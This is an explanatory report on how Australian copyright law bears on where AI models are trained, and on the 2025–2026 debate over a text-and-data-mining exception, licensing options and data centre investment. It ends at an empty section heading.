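# US tech investment as a motive for Australia's 2026 AI copyright proposals

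## How Australian copyright law bears on where AI models are trained

In September 2026, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government slides titled "AI on Australian Terms" in the Australian parliament. The slides outlined ways for AI companies to train on copyrighted work unless its owner had opted out, and Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* linked the plan to an effort to attract investment from American technology companies. Whether investment was the motive, and whether changing the law would attract it, depends partly on how copyright law treats the making of an AI model.

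Training means having a model learn from very large collections of text, images, sound or other data, which the developer has to copy. Australian copyright law bears mainly on training, rather than on inference, which is running the finished model to answer users' requests. It bears only on training that takes place in Australia, so a company selling an AI service to Australians can avoid most of that law by building the model elsewhere, and most companies do. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, reported in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that the United States had just under three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity as of May 2025. China had just under 15%, the European Union 5%, and all other countries combined, including Australia, just under 7%.

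### The copying that training involves

Section 31 of the *Copyright Act 1968* (published on the legal database AustLII) gives the rights holder (the copyright owner, whether the author or a company such as a publisher or record label) the exclusive right to reproduce a literary, dramatic or musical work "in a material form". According to *Training AI in Australia*, a guide by the intellectual property firm FB Rice, that phrase covers any storage of a work or a substantial part of one, including invisible electronic storage. Rubinstein (2005), in *Exclusive rights of copyright holders*, explains that converting a work into digital form is itself a reproduction under the Act, so scanning a printed book counts as reproducing it.

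Training a model involves several acts of copying. The developer copies works from the web or from files into a dataset. Software then makes temporary copies while cleaning and converting the files, and the machines hold the works in memory and storage during training. FB Rice treats each of these steps as a possible source of infringement. This copying takes place before the model is finished, even if the model never outputs a line from any of the works.

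The Act, as published by AustLII, exempts some temporary copies from infringement. Section 43A covers those made in the technical process of sending or receiving a communication, and section 43B covers those that are an incidental and necessary part of using a copy of a work. Section 43B does not apply if the source is an infringing copy, or if it was made abroad and would have infringed if made in Australia. A dataset that a developer keeps for months is hard to call temporary, and if the dataset infringes, section 43B does not protect the temporary copies that computers make from it.

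That leaves fair dealing, a group of exceptions that let people use a work without permission for particular purposes. UNSW's library guide *What is fair dealing?* lists them: news reporting, parody or satire, criticism or review, research or study, making a work accessible to someone with a disability, and advice from a lawyer or from a patent or trade marks attorney. A use must fit one of these purposes before its fairness is considered. Building a commercial chatbot is not on the list, and only research or study could arguably cover it.

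Section 40 covers fair dealing for research or study. According to AustLII's text, a court considers matters including the purpose of the dealing, the nature of the work, whether the user could have obtained it within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, the effect on its market or value, and, if the user copied only part of it, how much. Copying 10% of a published book, or a single chapter, generally counts as fair without further argument. Nearly all of these criteria count against commercial AI training, because developers copy whole works, many of them on sale, to build products that may compete with them. Even CSIRO, the national science agency, told the Productivity Commission that it faced "significant impediments" to relying on the exception for AI research, and a company building a product for sale is in a weaker position.

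Law firms differ mostly in how firmly they conclude that copying books without permission to train AI infringes Australian copyright. Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI training in Australia* says Australian courts would probably find infringement. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2025) says only that there is "a reasonable argument" for it.

Unlike Australian fair dealing, US fair use has no closed list of purposes. Judges weigh statutory factors, including the purpose and character of the use, which covers how far it transforms the original, and the effect on the market for the work. Mondaq's *Copyright and generative AI* reads the 2025 rulings in cases against Meta and Anthropic as showing that US judges are open to treating the training of language models as transformative and, in the right circumstances, fair. But the Productivity Commission counted over 40 ongoing cases against AI developers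 in May 2025, with few rulings from appeal courts and none from the Supreme Court. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* (2026) still described the scope of fair use as highly contested after the Australian government's announcements of July 2026. An unlicensed developer therefore has a serious defence in a US court but very little defence in an Australian one.

When the law firm MinterEllison published *An update on the copyright and AI saga*, Australian courts had not yet heard a dispute squarely about generative AI and copyright. The firm suggested this might be because most of the copying had happened overseas. Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI* makes the narrower point that the courts have not dealt with sections 43A and 43B in the context of AI systems. Lawyers broadly share the reading of the Act set out above, but it rests on the statute's wording rather than on a decided case.

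### Where the copying happens

Under section 36, as published by AustLII, a person infringes by doing one of the owner's exclusive acts "in Australia" without permission, or by authorising someone else to do it there. Whether the law applies to training depends on the location of the servers that make the copies, regardless of the author's nationality or where the developer is incorporated. Australian copyright law therefore covers training by a Californian company in Queensland but not training by an Australian company in Oregon. An Australian novelist whose book went into an American dataset has to sue in an American court under American law, including its fair use doctrine.

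Lawyers are less sure what happens when the finished model comes to Australia. According to the text on AustLII, section 37 makes it an infringement to import an "article" for sale or other trade purposes if the importer knew, or ought to have known, that making it in Australia would have infringed, and section 38 applies a similar test to people who sell such an article. MinterEllison's *AI copyright litigation in Australia* describes these rules as creating a hypothetical in which the law treats the imported item as if it had been made in Australia. This is easy to apply to pirated paperbacks but harder to apply to a trained model, which is a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts gradually until the model performs well. It is not obvious that this file contains anybody's book.

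The closest precedent is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Allens' *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders* (2025) suggests that Getty might otherwise have had a good case on copying, since the UK, like Australia, has neither a general fair use doctrine nor an exception for commercial data mining. Getty continued with a claim about importation but lost, because the court found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, held no copy of the pictures.

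A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, in *GEMA v OpenAI*. It held that a model reproduces protected content it has memorised, even if the content exists only as probabilities spread across the weights. In Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course?* (2026), copyright scholar David Lindsay believes the German judges "stretched things" and considers the scope for suing over offshore training doubtful. An Australian rights holder could still try an argument from the wording of section 37. The test is whether the *making* of the article would have infringed, and making a model involves a great deal of copying, whatever remains in the weights afterwards.

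### One model, two data centres

Suppose a developer trains a model on digital files of 50,000 books, many by Australian authors, without a licence for any of them, and people in Sydney use the model.

| Step | Training in a US data centre | Training in a Queensland data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the books into a dataset | US law applies; the developer can argue fair use | Reproduction in Australia; the developer needs permission |
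| Making temporary copies while cleaning the files and training | US law applies | Reproduction in Australia; section 43B probably does not help, because the source copies are unlicensed |
| Putting the finished weights on a server in Sydney | A possible importation claim, untested; a further question if the weights hold copies of the books | No importation, but the same question about what the weights hold |
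| Answering a Sydney user in fresh words | No obvious new copying of the books | The same |
| Answering a Sydney user with a long passage from one of the books | A separate Australian question about the output | The same |

If the American developer keeps the weights on its own servers and Sydney users reach them over the internet, the importation issue largely disappears too, since only the questions and answers cross the border. Users notice no difference, but the rights holder is in a much weaker position than in the Queensland case, where the first two steps alone could support a claim in an Australian court.

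Arrangements that split the work between Australia and another country tend to come at least partly under Australian law. A developer might assemble a dataset in the United States, where fair use may protect it, and then ship it to Queensland. Storing it there is a fresh reproduction, and the most obvious exception, section 43B, excludes foreign copies that would have infringed if made in Australia. If a company builds a model in the United States and then trains it further in Queensland on a few hundred Australian novels, the Act covers the further training but not the earlier work.

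Rights holders would still have to show that their books were in the dataset. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), Copyright Agency identified this as a practical weakness. (The agency is a collecting society, which licenses works for many rights holders and shares out the payments. CAIRG is the Copyright and AI Reference Group, through which the Attorney-General's Department consults creative, media and technology bodies.) The agency argued that developers have little incentive to take a licence if nobody can see what they have used and they think the risk of going without one is small. It mentioned a proposal from France to presume that AI providers have used cultural works unless the providers prove otherwise.

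### Two kinds of demand for data centres

Training and inference both use data centres. Training takes a great many chips running for a long time, and it produces a file that the developer can send anywhere. The developer is therefore fairly free to train in the country with the cheapest power or the most permissive law. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and there is some reason to run it near them.

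Copyright law mainly affects the training of AI models. A model does not usually copy its training books again when it answers questions, but inference can still involve copying, because some systems retrieve articles to answer questions and office workers paste news stories into prompts. Copyright Agency already offers businesses a licence for pasting stories into prompts. An AI company's decision to take space in an Australian data centre is therefore weak evidence of copyright's influence unless the purpose of the space is known. Anthropic's planned site in Queensland, for example, was expected to run models, and not to train them unless the law changed.

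The Productivity Commission thought that most of the economic benefit of AI in Australia would come from using models. It thought that attracting training would bring further gains, including more investment in supporting infrastructure such as data centres, and it accepted that the copyright rules push developers to train elsewhere. But it said that removing those barriers was potentially necessary and "not sufficient", because electricity costs and skilled labour also affect where developers train. FB Rice argues instead that clear rules and a habit of licensing make Australia an attractive place to train, which is hard to reconcile with where developers have trained models so far.

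### From permission to free use

A government that wants to change this position can choose among several rules, which differ in how much control they leave with the rights holder. Their effects also depend on the material, so a rule that suits a publisher may do nothing for a developer who needs the open web. The Productivity Commission separated works whose identifiable owners are used to selling licences, such as books, films and recorded music, from the mass of small websites and user posts. By some estimates there are over 200 million active websites. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the tokens, or units of data, used to train many language models.

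A voluntary licence, which the law now requires, gives the owner the most control, because the owner can refuse, set a price and attach conditions. When the music companies Merlin and Kobalt licensed songs to ElevenLabs, whose model generates music from written prompts, they obtained a ban on prompts containing artists' names or song titles. News Corp and HarperCollins have also made deals with AI developers. For a single blog post, though, finding the owner and bargaining can easily cost more than the post is worth for training.

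Collective licensing spreads that cost. Rights holders authorise a collecting society to negotiate for them, but they can stay out or leave, and the society can license only its members' works. Copyright Agency warned that substantial withdrawals can make a licence unviable, to the detriment of the members who stay.

An extended collective licence also covers rights holders in the same field who are not members of the collecting society, unless they exclude their works. Those who do not opt out are treated as consenting and are paid. Australia would need legislation to create such a licence. Collecting societies disagree about its value. Screenrights supports it as a compromise that would open licensing to smaller copyright holders, while Copyright Agency expects limited benefits for text and images at disproportionate administrative cost. For the open web, the Productivity Commission foresaw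 an administrator keeping records of up to hundreds of millions of websites and dividing the money among millions of owners.

Under a statutory licence, the copyright owner cannot refuse permission because Parliament grants it. The user pays a fee that the parties negotiate or, if they cannot agree, the Copyright Tribunal sets. Australia has long used such licences in education. Once a school or university undertakes to pay fair remuneration, even before the amount is known, its teachers may copy text and images from almost anywhere, including infringing websites. A statutory licence appeals to AI developers because it covers a whole category of material. Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025), which summarises the government's consultation paper of October 2025, records the counter-argument that Australian developers would be paying for material that foreign competitors may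 be able to take free. Pinsent Masons' *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators* ranks the statutory licence as the option with the most predictable cost and direct negotiation as the one with the least, roughly the reverse of the order of owner control.

A text-and-data-mining (TDM) exception lets others copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission. The European Union adopted an opt-out version in 2019, under which the exception applies until the owner objects in a recognised way. Placing this below a statutory licence is debatable. An owner who knows how to object can keep a work out of training, which a statutory licence would not allow, but one who does not know how gets neither control nor money. The EU directive specifies no standard method for objecting, so owners have tried many, and developers struggle to tell which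 objections are legally effective. An opt-out can also be combined with payment, as it was in parts of the September 2026 slides.

If a copyright exception for AI training has no opt-out, owners cannot control the training copies or charge for them. Singapore enacted such an exception in 2021, the only one the Productivity Commission knew of that was introduced to facilitate AI training. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, groups American fair use with Singapore's exception, and expects that investment would probably follow such a rule and that creators would need expensive litigation to control their work. Repealing the rule would not fully undo its effects, because it would not change the models developers had already trained.

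All the paid options compete with free copying elsewhere. If American courts read fair use broadly, a developer has little reason to pay for an Australian licence, however convenient, when it can train in the United States without paying and serve Australian users from there. Lindsay has raised the idea of a levy on supplying generative AI models in Australia, which would apply wherever the training took place and would not require authors to prove that a particular book was infringed. The levy would need a separate, carefully drafted statute because of the constitutional problems that defeated a proposed levy on blank tapes in the 1990s, and Lindsay expects the US administration to treat it as a tax on American companies.

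## The 2025 proposal for an exception and the government's refusal

Official advice to loosen Australian copyright law predates generative AI. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission, a federal agency that reviews legislation, recommended fair use on the American model or, failing that, a new fair dealing exception that would permit text and data mining. The argument, as the Productivity Commission later explained it, is that copyright protects how an author expresses information but not the information itself, and mining a text extracts only the information. This argument concerns the proper limits of copyright and does not depend on investment in data centres. The Productivity Commission also recommended fair use in 2016. The government indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt it, and Australia kept its closed list of permitted purposes.

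### The argument from investment

By the middle of 2025 the technology industry was asking for much the same change for a different reason. The most prominent advocate was Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a speech to the National Press Club on 30 July, published in edited form as *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism* (Farquhar 2025), he argued that Australia could host data centres for the whole of Southeast Asia.

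Farquhar said that companies choosing a site consider building costs, power and water, the country's laws, skilled staff and access to advanced chips. He said Australia scored well on all of these, but some things still held it back. He put copyright law first, ahead of a shortage of tradespeople and foreign governments' wish to keep their data under their own laws. He asked the attorney-general to act urgently on fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, and said that fixing "this one thing could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment".

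He cited no study for the billions and named no company that had taken a project elsewhere because of copyright. The only large figure he cited research for was the Tech Council's estimate that the economy could gain up to A$115 billion a year by 2030 if Australian businesses adopted existing AI tools. Adopting those tools does not require anyone to train a model in Australia.

Farquhar also called the law a barrier to companies "training or hosting" their models in Australia, although hosting carries much less copyright risk than training. Several services he cited to explain why data centres matter, such as Netflix and an app that reroutes drivers around traffic, need hosting but not a copyright exception.

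His more persuasive point was that creators gain little from the present arrangement. Developers train on Australian works overseas, so copyright holders receive no extra money and Australia loses the economic benefit too. If that is right, creators would lose less from an exception than it seems, but his point does not show how much investment would follow.

On 12 August Scott Farquhar told the ABC television program *7.30* that nearly any use of AI to mine or search data was probably illegal in Australia, and that this "hurts a lot of investment". Startup Daily (2025) reported that he also said in the interview that he would not mind others taking Atlassian's intellectual property without payment if it led to better software. The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025) objected that the American law he wanted Australia to copy was unsettled.

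Not all of the Tech Council's members were enthusiastic about its copyright campaign. Capital Brief saw a screenshot of an anonymous question submitted at one of the council's online meetings. The questioner complained that the campaign "primarily benefits a small segment" of members and put the council's reputation at risk. One question is thin evidence of a split, but a split would make sense commercially, because few Australian technology companies train large language models and the rest had little to gain from a fight with musicians and novelists.

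### What the Productivity Commission floated

A week after the speech, the Productivity Commission published the interim report of an inquiry into data and digital technology that Treasurer Jim Chalmers had ordered in December 2024. The report discussed copyright in a case study of about five pages, but none of its draft recommendations were about copyright. Because the government had already rejected fair use, the Commission asked for views on a narrower change, adding text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes.

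The proposed exception would have let AI developers copy works for training without permission, but only if the copying was fair in the circumstances. The Commission said the exception would not be a "blank cheque" and suggested that legislation or official guidance might specify which uses were likely to qualify. The exception would have covered all computer analysis that looks for patterns in text or data, including ordinary statistical research. The Commission also asked whether it should cover commercial uses.

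The Commission was much more cautious than Farquhar about the effect on investment. It observed that large models were trained overseas and called it "unclear" whether an exception would change that. Australians could use those models with or without an exception. It thought an exception might make a difference for smaller models that need less computing power, built by research institutions, medical technology firms and research service companies. Such projects are very different from data centres for Southeast Asia.

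The interim report estimated that AI could add roughly A$116 billion to GDP over ten years, a figure readers could easily attach to the copyright proposal. The Commission reviewed studies that put AI's effect on multifactor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital combined) at between 0.5% and 13% over the decade, and judged a gain above 2.3% likely. In what it called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a 2.3% gain would raise output per hour worked by about 4.3% and produce the extra A$116 billion.

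This estimate covered AI as a whole, and the Commission did not estimate what the exception alone would add. UTS (2025), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, questioned whether productivity gains could justify an exception when there was good reason to doubt them.

Ministers immediately distanced themselves from the idea. Chalmers appeared on *7.30* on 6 August, after spending the afternoon with superannuation funds and other institutions that together manage A$3 trillion. According to Treasury's transcript, *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025), he saw a "massive opportunity" in data centres that did not necessarily depend on the copyright change Farquhar wanted. He thought Australia had to get energy, planning approvals and skills right. He also said the government had no plans to "change or weaken" copyright.

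Industry Minister Tim Ayres went a little further the same day. Copyright Agency (2025) reported that he said the government had no plans to change copyright law in relation to AI, and that there was no ambiguity about how the law applied to training. In *Productivity Commission*, an article for The Nightly, Curtis described Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as brushing off calls to weaken the law.

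Chalmers, the treasurer, had heard the argument that copyright reform would bring investment, and he publicly declined to accept it. He said only that the data centre industry could grow without an exception, and did not deny that one might attract some AI training. His answer is compatible with a government later deciding that it wanted the training as well.

### The Senate hearing

The creative industries were able to respond on 30 September, at a Senate inquiry into the government's National Cultural Policy "and any other related matters" (Senate Environment and Communications References Committee, *Terms of Reference*). Under questioning, representatives of the Productivity Commission admitted that it had not consulted major creative organisations, including the collecting societies, before its interim report, and that it had not modelled how an exception would affect the creative economy.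 It had consulted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Startup Daily's *AI is 'taking money away' from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025).

The first admission needs some qualification, because the interim report cites written responses from the music bodies APRA AMCOS and ARIA and quotes others from Copyright Agency and the government arts body Creative Australia. The Commission's failure was presumably that it did not meet these organisations. That is still a serious gap, since it had met the companies that stood to benefit from an exception.

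The Guardian's *Briggs warns Australia will struggle to 'get the genie back'* (2025) reported the commissioners' defence. Julie Abramson said they had an "open mind" and had published an interim report to get feedback. Stephen King said that when training takes place overseas, Australian creators generally receive nothing and Australia misses out on the development. Farquhar had made a similar argument two months earlier. Liberal senator Sarah Henderson accused the Commission of "waving the white flag".

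The newspaper also called the exception a key recommendation of the interim report, which it was not. The mistake was common and partly understandable, because the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, had said publicly that changing copyright law could help local AI companies compete.

Musicians told the committee that developers could afford licences but did not want to pay for them. Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, also objected to making copyright owners opt out, because it would pit individual Australians against billion-dollar companies, some of which had already ignored such requests. Neither the Tech Council nor OpenAI appeared. The committee's chair, Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, said OpenAI had not replied to its invitation, and the Tech Council reportedly had nobody available.

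The lack of modelling left both sides with figures that did not measure the effect of the exception. The Australian Writers' Guild's *Australian writers blast Productivity Commission's lack of modelling in AI Report* (2025) cited research the Guild had commissioned, which put the losses by 2035 at more than A$1.7 billion in wages and 2,000 creative jobs. Those losses, like the Commission's A$116 billion gain, were estimated for AI generally. Writers could lose that work to models trained in the United States even if Australia did not change its Copyright Act.

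King told the senators that the Commission had received over 400 submissions about copyright since the interim report. ADMA, a marketing industry body, gives a total of 774, but that is for the whole inquiry, which also covered privacy, access to data and financial reporting.

Microsoft supported an exception and cited a British study that linked one to more investment in fields such as healthcare and finance. Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) argued that Australia did not need an exception to develop AI or host data centres, and that the pressure for one came mainly from multinational companies pursuing a global position. The treasurer also held that hosting data centres did not require an exception.

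### What Rowland ruled out

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, the minister responsible for copyright, announced the government's refusal on 26 October 2025. In the media release *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she wrote that the government was consulting on possible updates to copyright law, but that "this will not include a Text and Data Mining Exception". She wrote that part of the technology sector had called for a "broad" exception that would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission to train AI systems".

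The plainer reading of the refusal is that the government ruled out any text-and-data-mining exception, including one with an opt-out like the European Union's. *Creators first?* (2025), by the law firm Mallesons, described the government as ruling out a "broad" exception, which might suggest that a limited one was still possible. That word came from Rowland's account of what the industry had requested and does not appear in the refusal itself. On either reading, the refusal did not extend to rules that require payment. The same release announced that CAIRG, the government's copyright and AI reference group, would consider a paid collective licensing framework.

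In the same release, Rowland said the government had repeatedly stated that "there are no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI". This assurance is broader than the refusal, because many changes other than a text-and-data-mining exception could weaken a copyright owner's position. It is also a weaker commitment, because "no plans" describes what a government intends at the time, and people can disagree about whether a particular change weakens copyright.

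| Possible rule | Did the refusal cover it? | Would it weaken copyright protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for training, with no opt-out | Yes | Yes |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | Yes, on the plainer reading | Yes, since an owner who did nothing would lose control and receive no payment |
| Paid extended collective licence with an opt-out | No | Arguable: owners who did nothing would be paid but would not have been asked |
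| Paid statutory licence | No | Arguable: owners would gain a fee and lose the right to refuse |

Attorney-General Rowland repeated both statements in Parliament on 27 October, in almost the same words (*Questions without notice*, 2025). She went beyond "no plans" on radio that day, saying in *ABC Radio Interview* that there would be "no weakening by this Government" of copyright law over AI and promising not to introduce changes that would water down the Act.

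The interviewer, Sabra Lane, then asked twice whether authors who did not want their books used at all could prevent it. Rowland replied that the Act already offered ways to do that, but that people disagreed about whether the law was clear enough, and the reference group was looking into it. Ayres had said in August that the law was unambiguous. Rowland did not guarantee authors a right to refuse.

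The government's position had also shifted since August, when Chalmers and Ayres said there were no plans to change copyright law. By late October, Rowland was promising an "ambitious set of reforms" and saying that the Act needed to adapt to AI. The government's assurance now covered only changes that would weaken protection, which left it far more room to amend the law. This was not a reversal, and some of the reforms under discussion, such as a cheaper forum for small infringement claims, would help creators.

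In her October 2025 release, Rowland justified the refusal by the need to give creators certainty, and she encouraged the two industries to find workable solutions together. The government's public position was that creators should be paid. The release did not mention data centres or foreign investment, so it does not show what the government privately thought of the investment argument.

### The advice to wait

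The Productivity Commission delivered its final report to Chalmers on 10 December 2025 and published it on 19 December. It no longer presented an exception as an option for the near future. The Commission said that changing copyright law would be "premature" and that the government should spend three years monitoring whether a market developed for licensing material from the open web, how AI affected creators' royalty income, and how far foreign courts let developers rely on exceptions such as fair use. If problems remained after that, the government could order an independent review.

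The Commission worried mainly that an exception would interfere with a licensing market that was just forming, because developers would have less reason to pay for works they could legally copy for free. Confining the exception to the open web would not solve this, because the same article may appear both on a website and in a printed newspaper. The Commission was also sceptical of an opt-out, given the confusion in the European Union, the only jurisdiction to have attached one to such an exception.

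The Commission quoted Farquhar's speech as an example of the industry's argument, but it had found no economic modelling of how a change in copyright law would affect investment in AI training in Australia. The nearest substitute was a study of the United Kingdom by the consultancy Europe Economics. It estimated that a commercial exception would raise investment in activities related to text and data mining by between £0.8 billion and £1.8 billion, compared with keeping Britain's existing exception for non-commercial research. The Commission considered this effect "very modest" for an economy of that size. Applying the estimate to Australia would be guesswork because the economy and existing law are different, but the study does not support the idea that copyright reform alone would attract investment on the scale Farquhar described.

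The Commission also thought the value of an exception would depend on how American courts interpreted fair use. If they read it narrowly, developers would need licences in the United States too, and Australia would become more competitive without changing its law. An Australian exception might do more to attract training if they read it broadly. However, a free exception could be more attractive if American courts were strict, because Australia would then offer developers something they could no longer get at home. The Commission would presumably answer that Australia should not give away creators' rights to win business it might get anyway.

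ARIA, the record companies' association, welcomed the report as confirmation that nothing currently justified changing the law or intervening in licensing (ARIA, 2025). The Australian Writers' Guild was dissatisfied because three years of monitoring would do nothing about the copying that had already taken place.

The Commission had postponed the idea of an exception. It wrote that most of the difficulties might diminish with time, and that an exception could become appropriate if creators' incomes kept growing and the legal uncertainty overseas was resolved. It suggested considering statutory or collective licences if unpaid training significantly reduced those incomes. For the moment, it also advised against new licensing schemes, including the extended collective licence that the government was already discussing with CAIRG.

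## Data centre policy and the licensing consultation, December 2025 to June 2026

In December 2025, the Productivity Commission advised the government to leave copyright law unchanged for three years. By then, Industry Minister Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, were already trying to bring data centres and AI companies to Australia. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland was separately consulting on how AI developers should license copyrighted works. Until March 2026, the ministers said little in public about how the push for investment and the licensing consultation affected each other.

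### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the government released its AI strategy, the *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), with a foreword by Ayres and Charlton. The plan had three goals: capturing the economic opportunity of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Foreign investment came under the first goal, and the department called such investment critical for economic security, jobs and national resilience. It hoped the plan would give global investors "confidence and certainty".

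The government offered foreign investors mostly administrative help. A contact point called the Investor Front Door would help large projects through approvals, the trade agency Austrade would promote Australia abroad, and the government would explore coordinating data centre approvals with the states. It would still screen some investments on national interest and security grounds.

The department put investment in Australian data centres in 2024 at A$10 billion, which the property consultancy Knight Frank ranked second in the world after the United States. It also counted plans announced between 2023 and 2025 that "could scale up to" more than A$100 billion. Much of the larger figure was not yet committed. One project alone had a potential value of A$73.3 billion but an initial investment of A$4.5 billion.

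The National AI Plan discussed copyright under "Mitigate harms", alongside consumer protection and sexual deepfakes, rather than in its chapter on attracting investment. It said that the Attorney-General's Department was consulting on possible updates to the law, and that the government had given creators certainty by ruling out a text-and-data-mining exception. It also listed "clear legal protections" among Australia's attractions for data centres. This is only weak evidence against the idea that investment was already driving copyright policy in December 2025, because the government had refused the exception five weeks earlier and was unlikely to reopen the question in a published strategy.

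The department recognised that models need data. It promised to explore opening government datasets for AI training, perhaps including economic data from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and to work with industry to "unlock private sector data". It did not say whether private data included books, music or news.

### What the government asked of data centres

The plan had promised national principles for data centres. Ayres, energy minister Chris Bowen and Charlton announced them as "expectations" on 23 March in the release *An Australian approach to AI* (2026). Rowland did not sign it.

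In the department's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), the government asked operators of new or expanded sites to serve the national interest, including national security and control over Australian data. It expected them to secure new clean generation or storage to offset their energy demand, pay their share of grid costs and help keep the grid stable. It wanted them to cool their machines efficiently, use non-drinking water where possible and report their water use. It also asked them to create secure, well-paid jobs and train local workers. Companies that provide large-scale computing were also expected to offer it on favourable terms to Australian start-ups, researchers and not-for-profits, and to base engineers and researchers in the country.

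The expectations contained nothing about copyright or paying the people whose work trains AI models, beyond a general reminder that existing Australian law still applied.

The data centre expectations are not legally binding, but they will influence which projects federal regulators put first, according to *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, by the law firm HWL Ebsworth. Energy-intensive proposals that do not align closely with the expectations will get no priority. That gives the federal government some leverage over companies that want quick approvals, but Ayres acknowledged that state governments lead many of them.

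At the launch, Charlton made the expectations sound stricter than they were, saying they "require" operators to meet all their new power demand from additional renewable sources. The document says "should" and accepts storage as well as generation. He declined to set percentages because sites differ too much for a single target. Senator David Pocock wanted regulation instead, and doubted that large technology companies would do the right thing just because the government expected them to. By June, according to Charlton's *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, most states had backed the energy principles and officials were working out how to apply them.

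The expectations show how the industry ministers thought about bargaining with investors. In his *Speech to Sydney Institute*, also in June, Charlton described them as what Australia wanted in return for "access to our grid, our land and our market". He argued that the country had set its terms for gas exporters too late and should not repeat the mistake. At that stage the expectations covered power, water, jobs and computing time, but not payment for creative work.

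### Three ways to license

Rowland consulted through CAIRG, a reference group that her predecessor, Mark Dreyfus, had announced in December 2023. The group met on 28 October 2025, two days after Rowland refused the exception. The department then sent members a consultation paper and asked for responses by 11 December.

More than 70 companies and organisations were due to take part, according to Capital Brief's *Labor to hear from OpenAI, Microsoft, News Corp*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the participants, along with broadcasters, publishers, universities, libraries and individual academics. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is not listed, although it became the most prominent company in the Australian debate during 2026.

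A steering committee of 20 helps the department test ideas and refine its questions. Eight of its seats belong to collecting societies and associations of authors, publishers, broadcasters, film studios and record companies. The technology industry's main representatives are the Tech Council and the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA). The committee does not decide policy, and AI companies could also argue their case directly to the industry ministers.

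The consultation paper offered three options. The arguments below are those the paper itself gave, as summarised by Thomson Geer.

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Keep voluntary licences | Pays rights holders, and avoids rewriting a complex law on forecasts that may prove wrong | Slow and costly, especially for small developers; some owners are hard to find |
| B. Create a statutory licence | One licence covers a whole category of material, and the legal certainty might give Australian developers an advantage | Owners cannot refuse, and developers pay for material that foreign competitors may get free |
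| C. Allow extended collective licences | Covers the works of non-members too, while letting owners leave and bargain for themselves | Loses value to developers if many owners leave |

Investment was also a consideration in the consultation. The paper's stated aims included continued growth of an internationally competitive AI industry and fair sharing of the benefits. Pinsent Masons thought the choice of licensing model would be "a material factor" in Australia's competitiveness. A government could therefore consult on paid licensing partly to encourage AI development in Australia, while still refusing a free exception.

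The technology industry did not necessarily want the schemes that would make licensing simpler. AIIA (2025) supported Option A and opposed the other two options, saying they would disrupt a developing market, impose inflexible structures and deter investment. Yet Pinsent Masons had judged a statutory licence the most predictable choice for data centre operators. One explanation for AIIA's position is that developers would still have to pay a statutory fee, however predictable, whereas under voluntary licensing they can license the few collections they most want and train on everything else in another country.

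Small rights holders had more reason to want a change. Screenrights, which licenses film and television, surveyed its members and found that 82.3% of those who might consider licensing to AI developers were unable to do so directly or unsure whether they could. The figure excludes members who would not consider a licence, and it combines those who face an obstacle with those who may never have tried. It still suggests that leaving the parties to negotiate would suit a large publisher better than an independent documentary maker.

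By April 2026 the government had not chosen an option. According to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, the consultation responses were informing the department's advice to ministers. Parliament amended the Copyright Act on 31 March, but on other subjects. One change limits the remedies against people who use "orphan" works, whose owners cannot be found. A user must first make a reasonably diligent search for the owner and keep a record of it, which is hardly feasible for a developer copying millions of web pages.

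### The reply to the Senate

In March the government also responded to a Senate committee's inquiry into AI adoption. Technology companies and others had told the committee that copyright was holding the industry back. According to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), the body that handles copyright for schools and public vocational colleges said that Australian law placed "significant impediments" on developing and using AI because it had no equivalent of American fair use. Copyright Agency replied that developers could already license a vast range of material.

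The Australian Government (2026) took no position on whether copyright was a barrier. It repeated that it was not considering a text-and-data-mining exception, and said it was working with the creative, media and technology sectors on ways to encourage innovation while protecting creators. It listed three priorities for CAIRG: licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. It was still considering the group's feedback.

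The three did not include a duty on developers to disclose their training data, even though the department had consulted CAIRG on transparency in 2024. The government said only that it might consult on other issues later. This did not resolve Copyright Agency's complaint that secrecy about training data discourages licensing.

The industry department coordinated the response and consulted the Attorney-General's Department, so the two departments had agreed on a text. The response dealt with data centres and copyright in separate chapters. According to the data centre chapter, having the infrastructure in Australia could help keep intellectual property onshore and support Australian models, but the chapter did not mention copyright as a condition of either.

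### "The status quo is not working"

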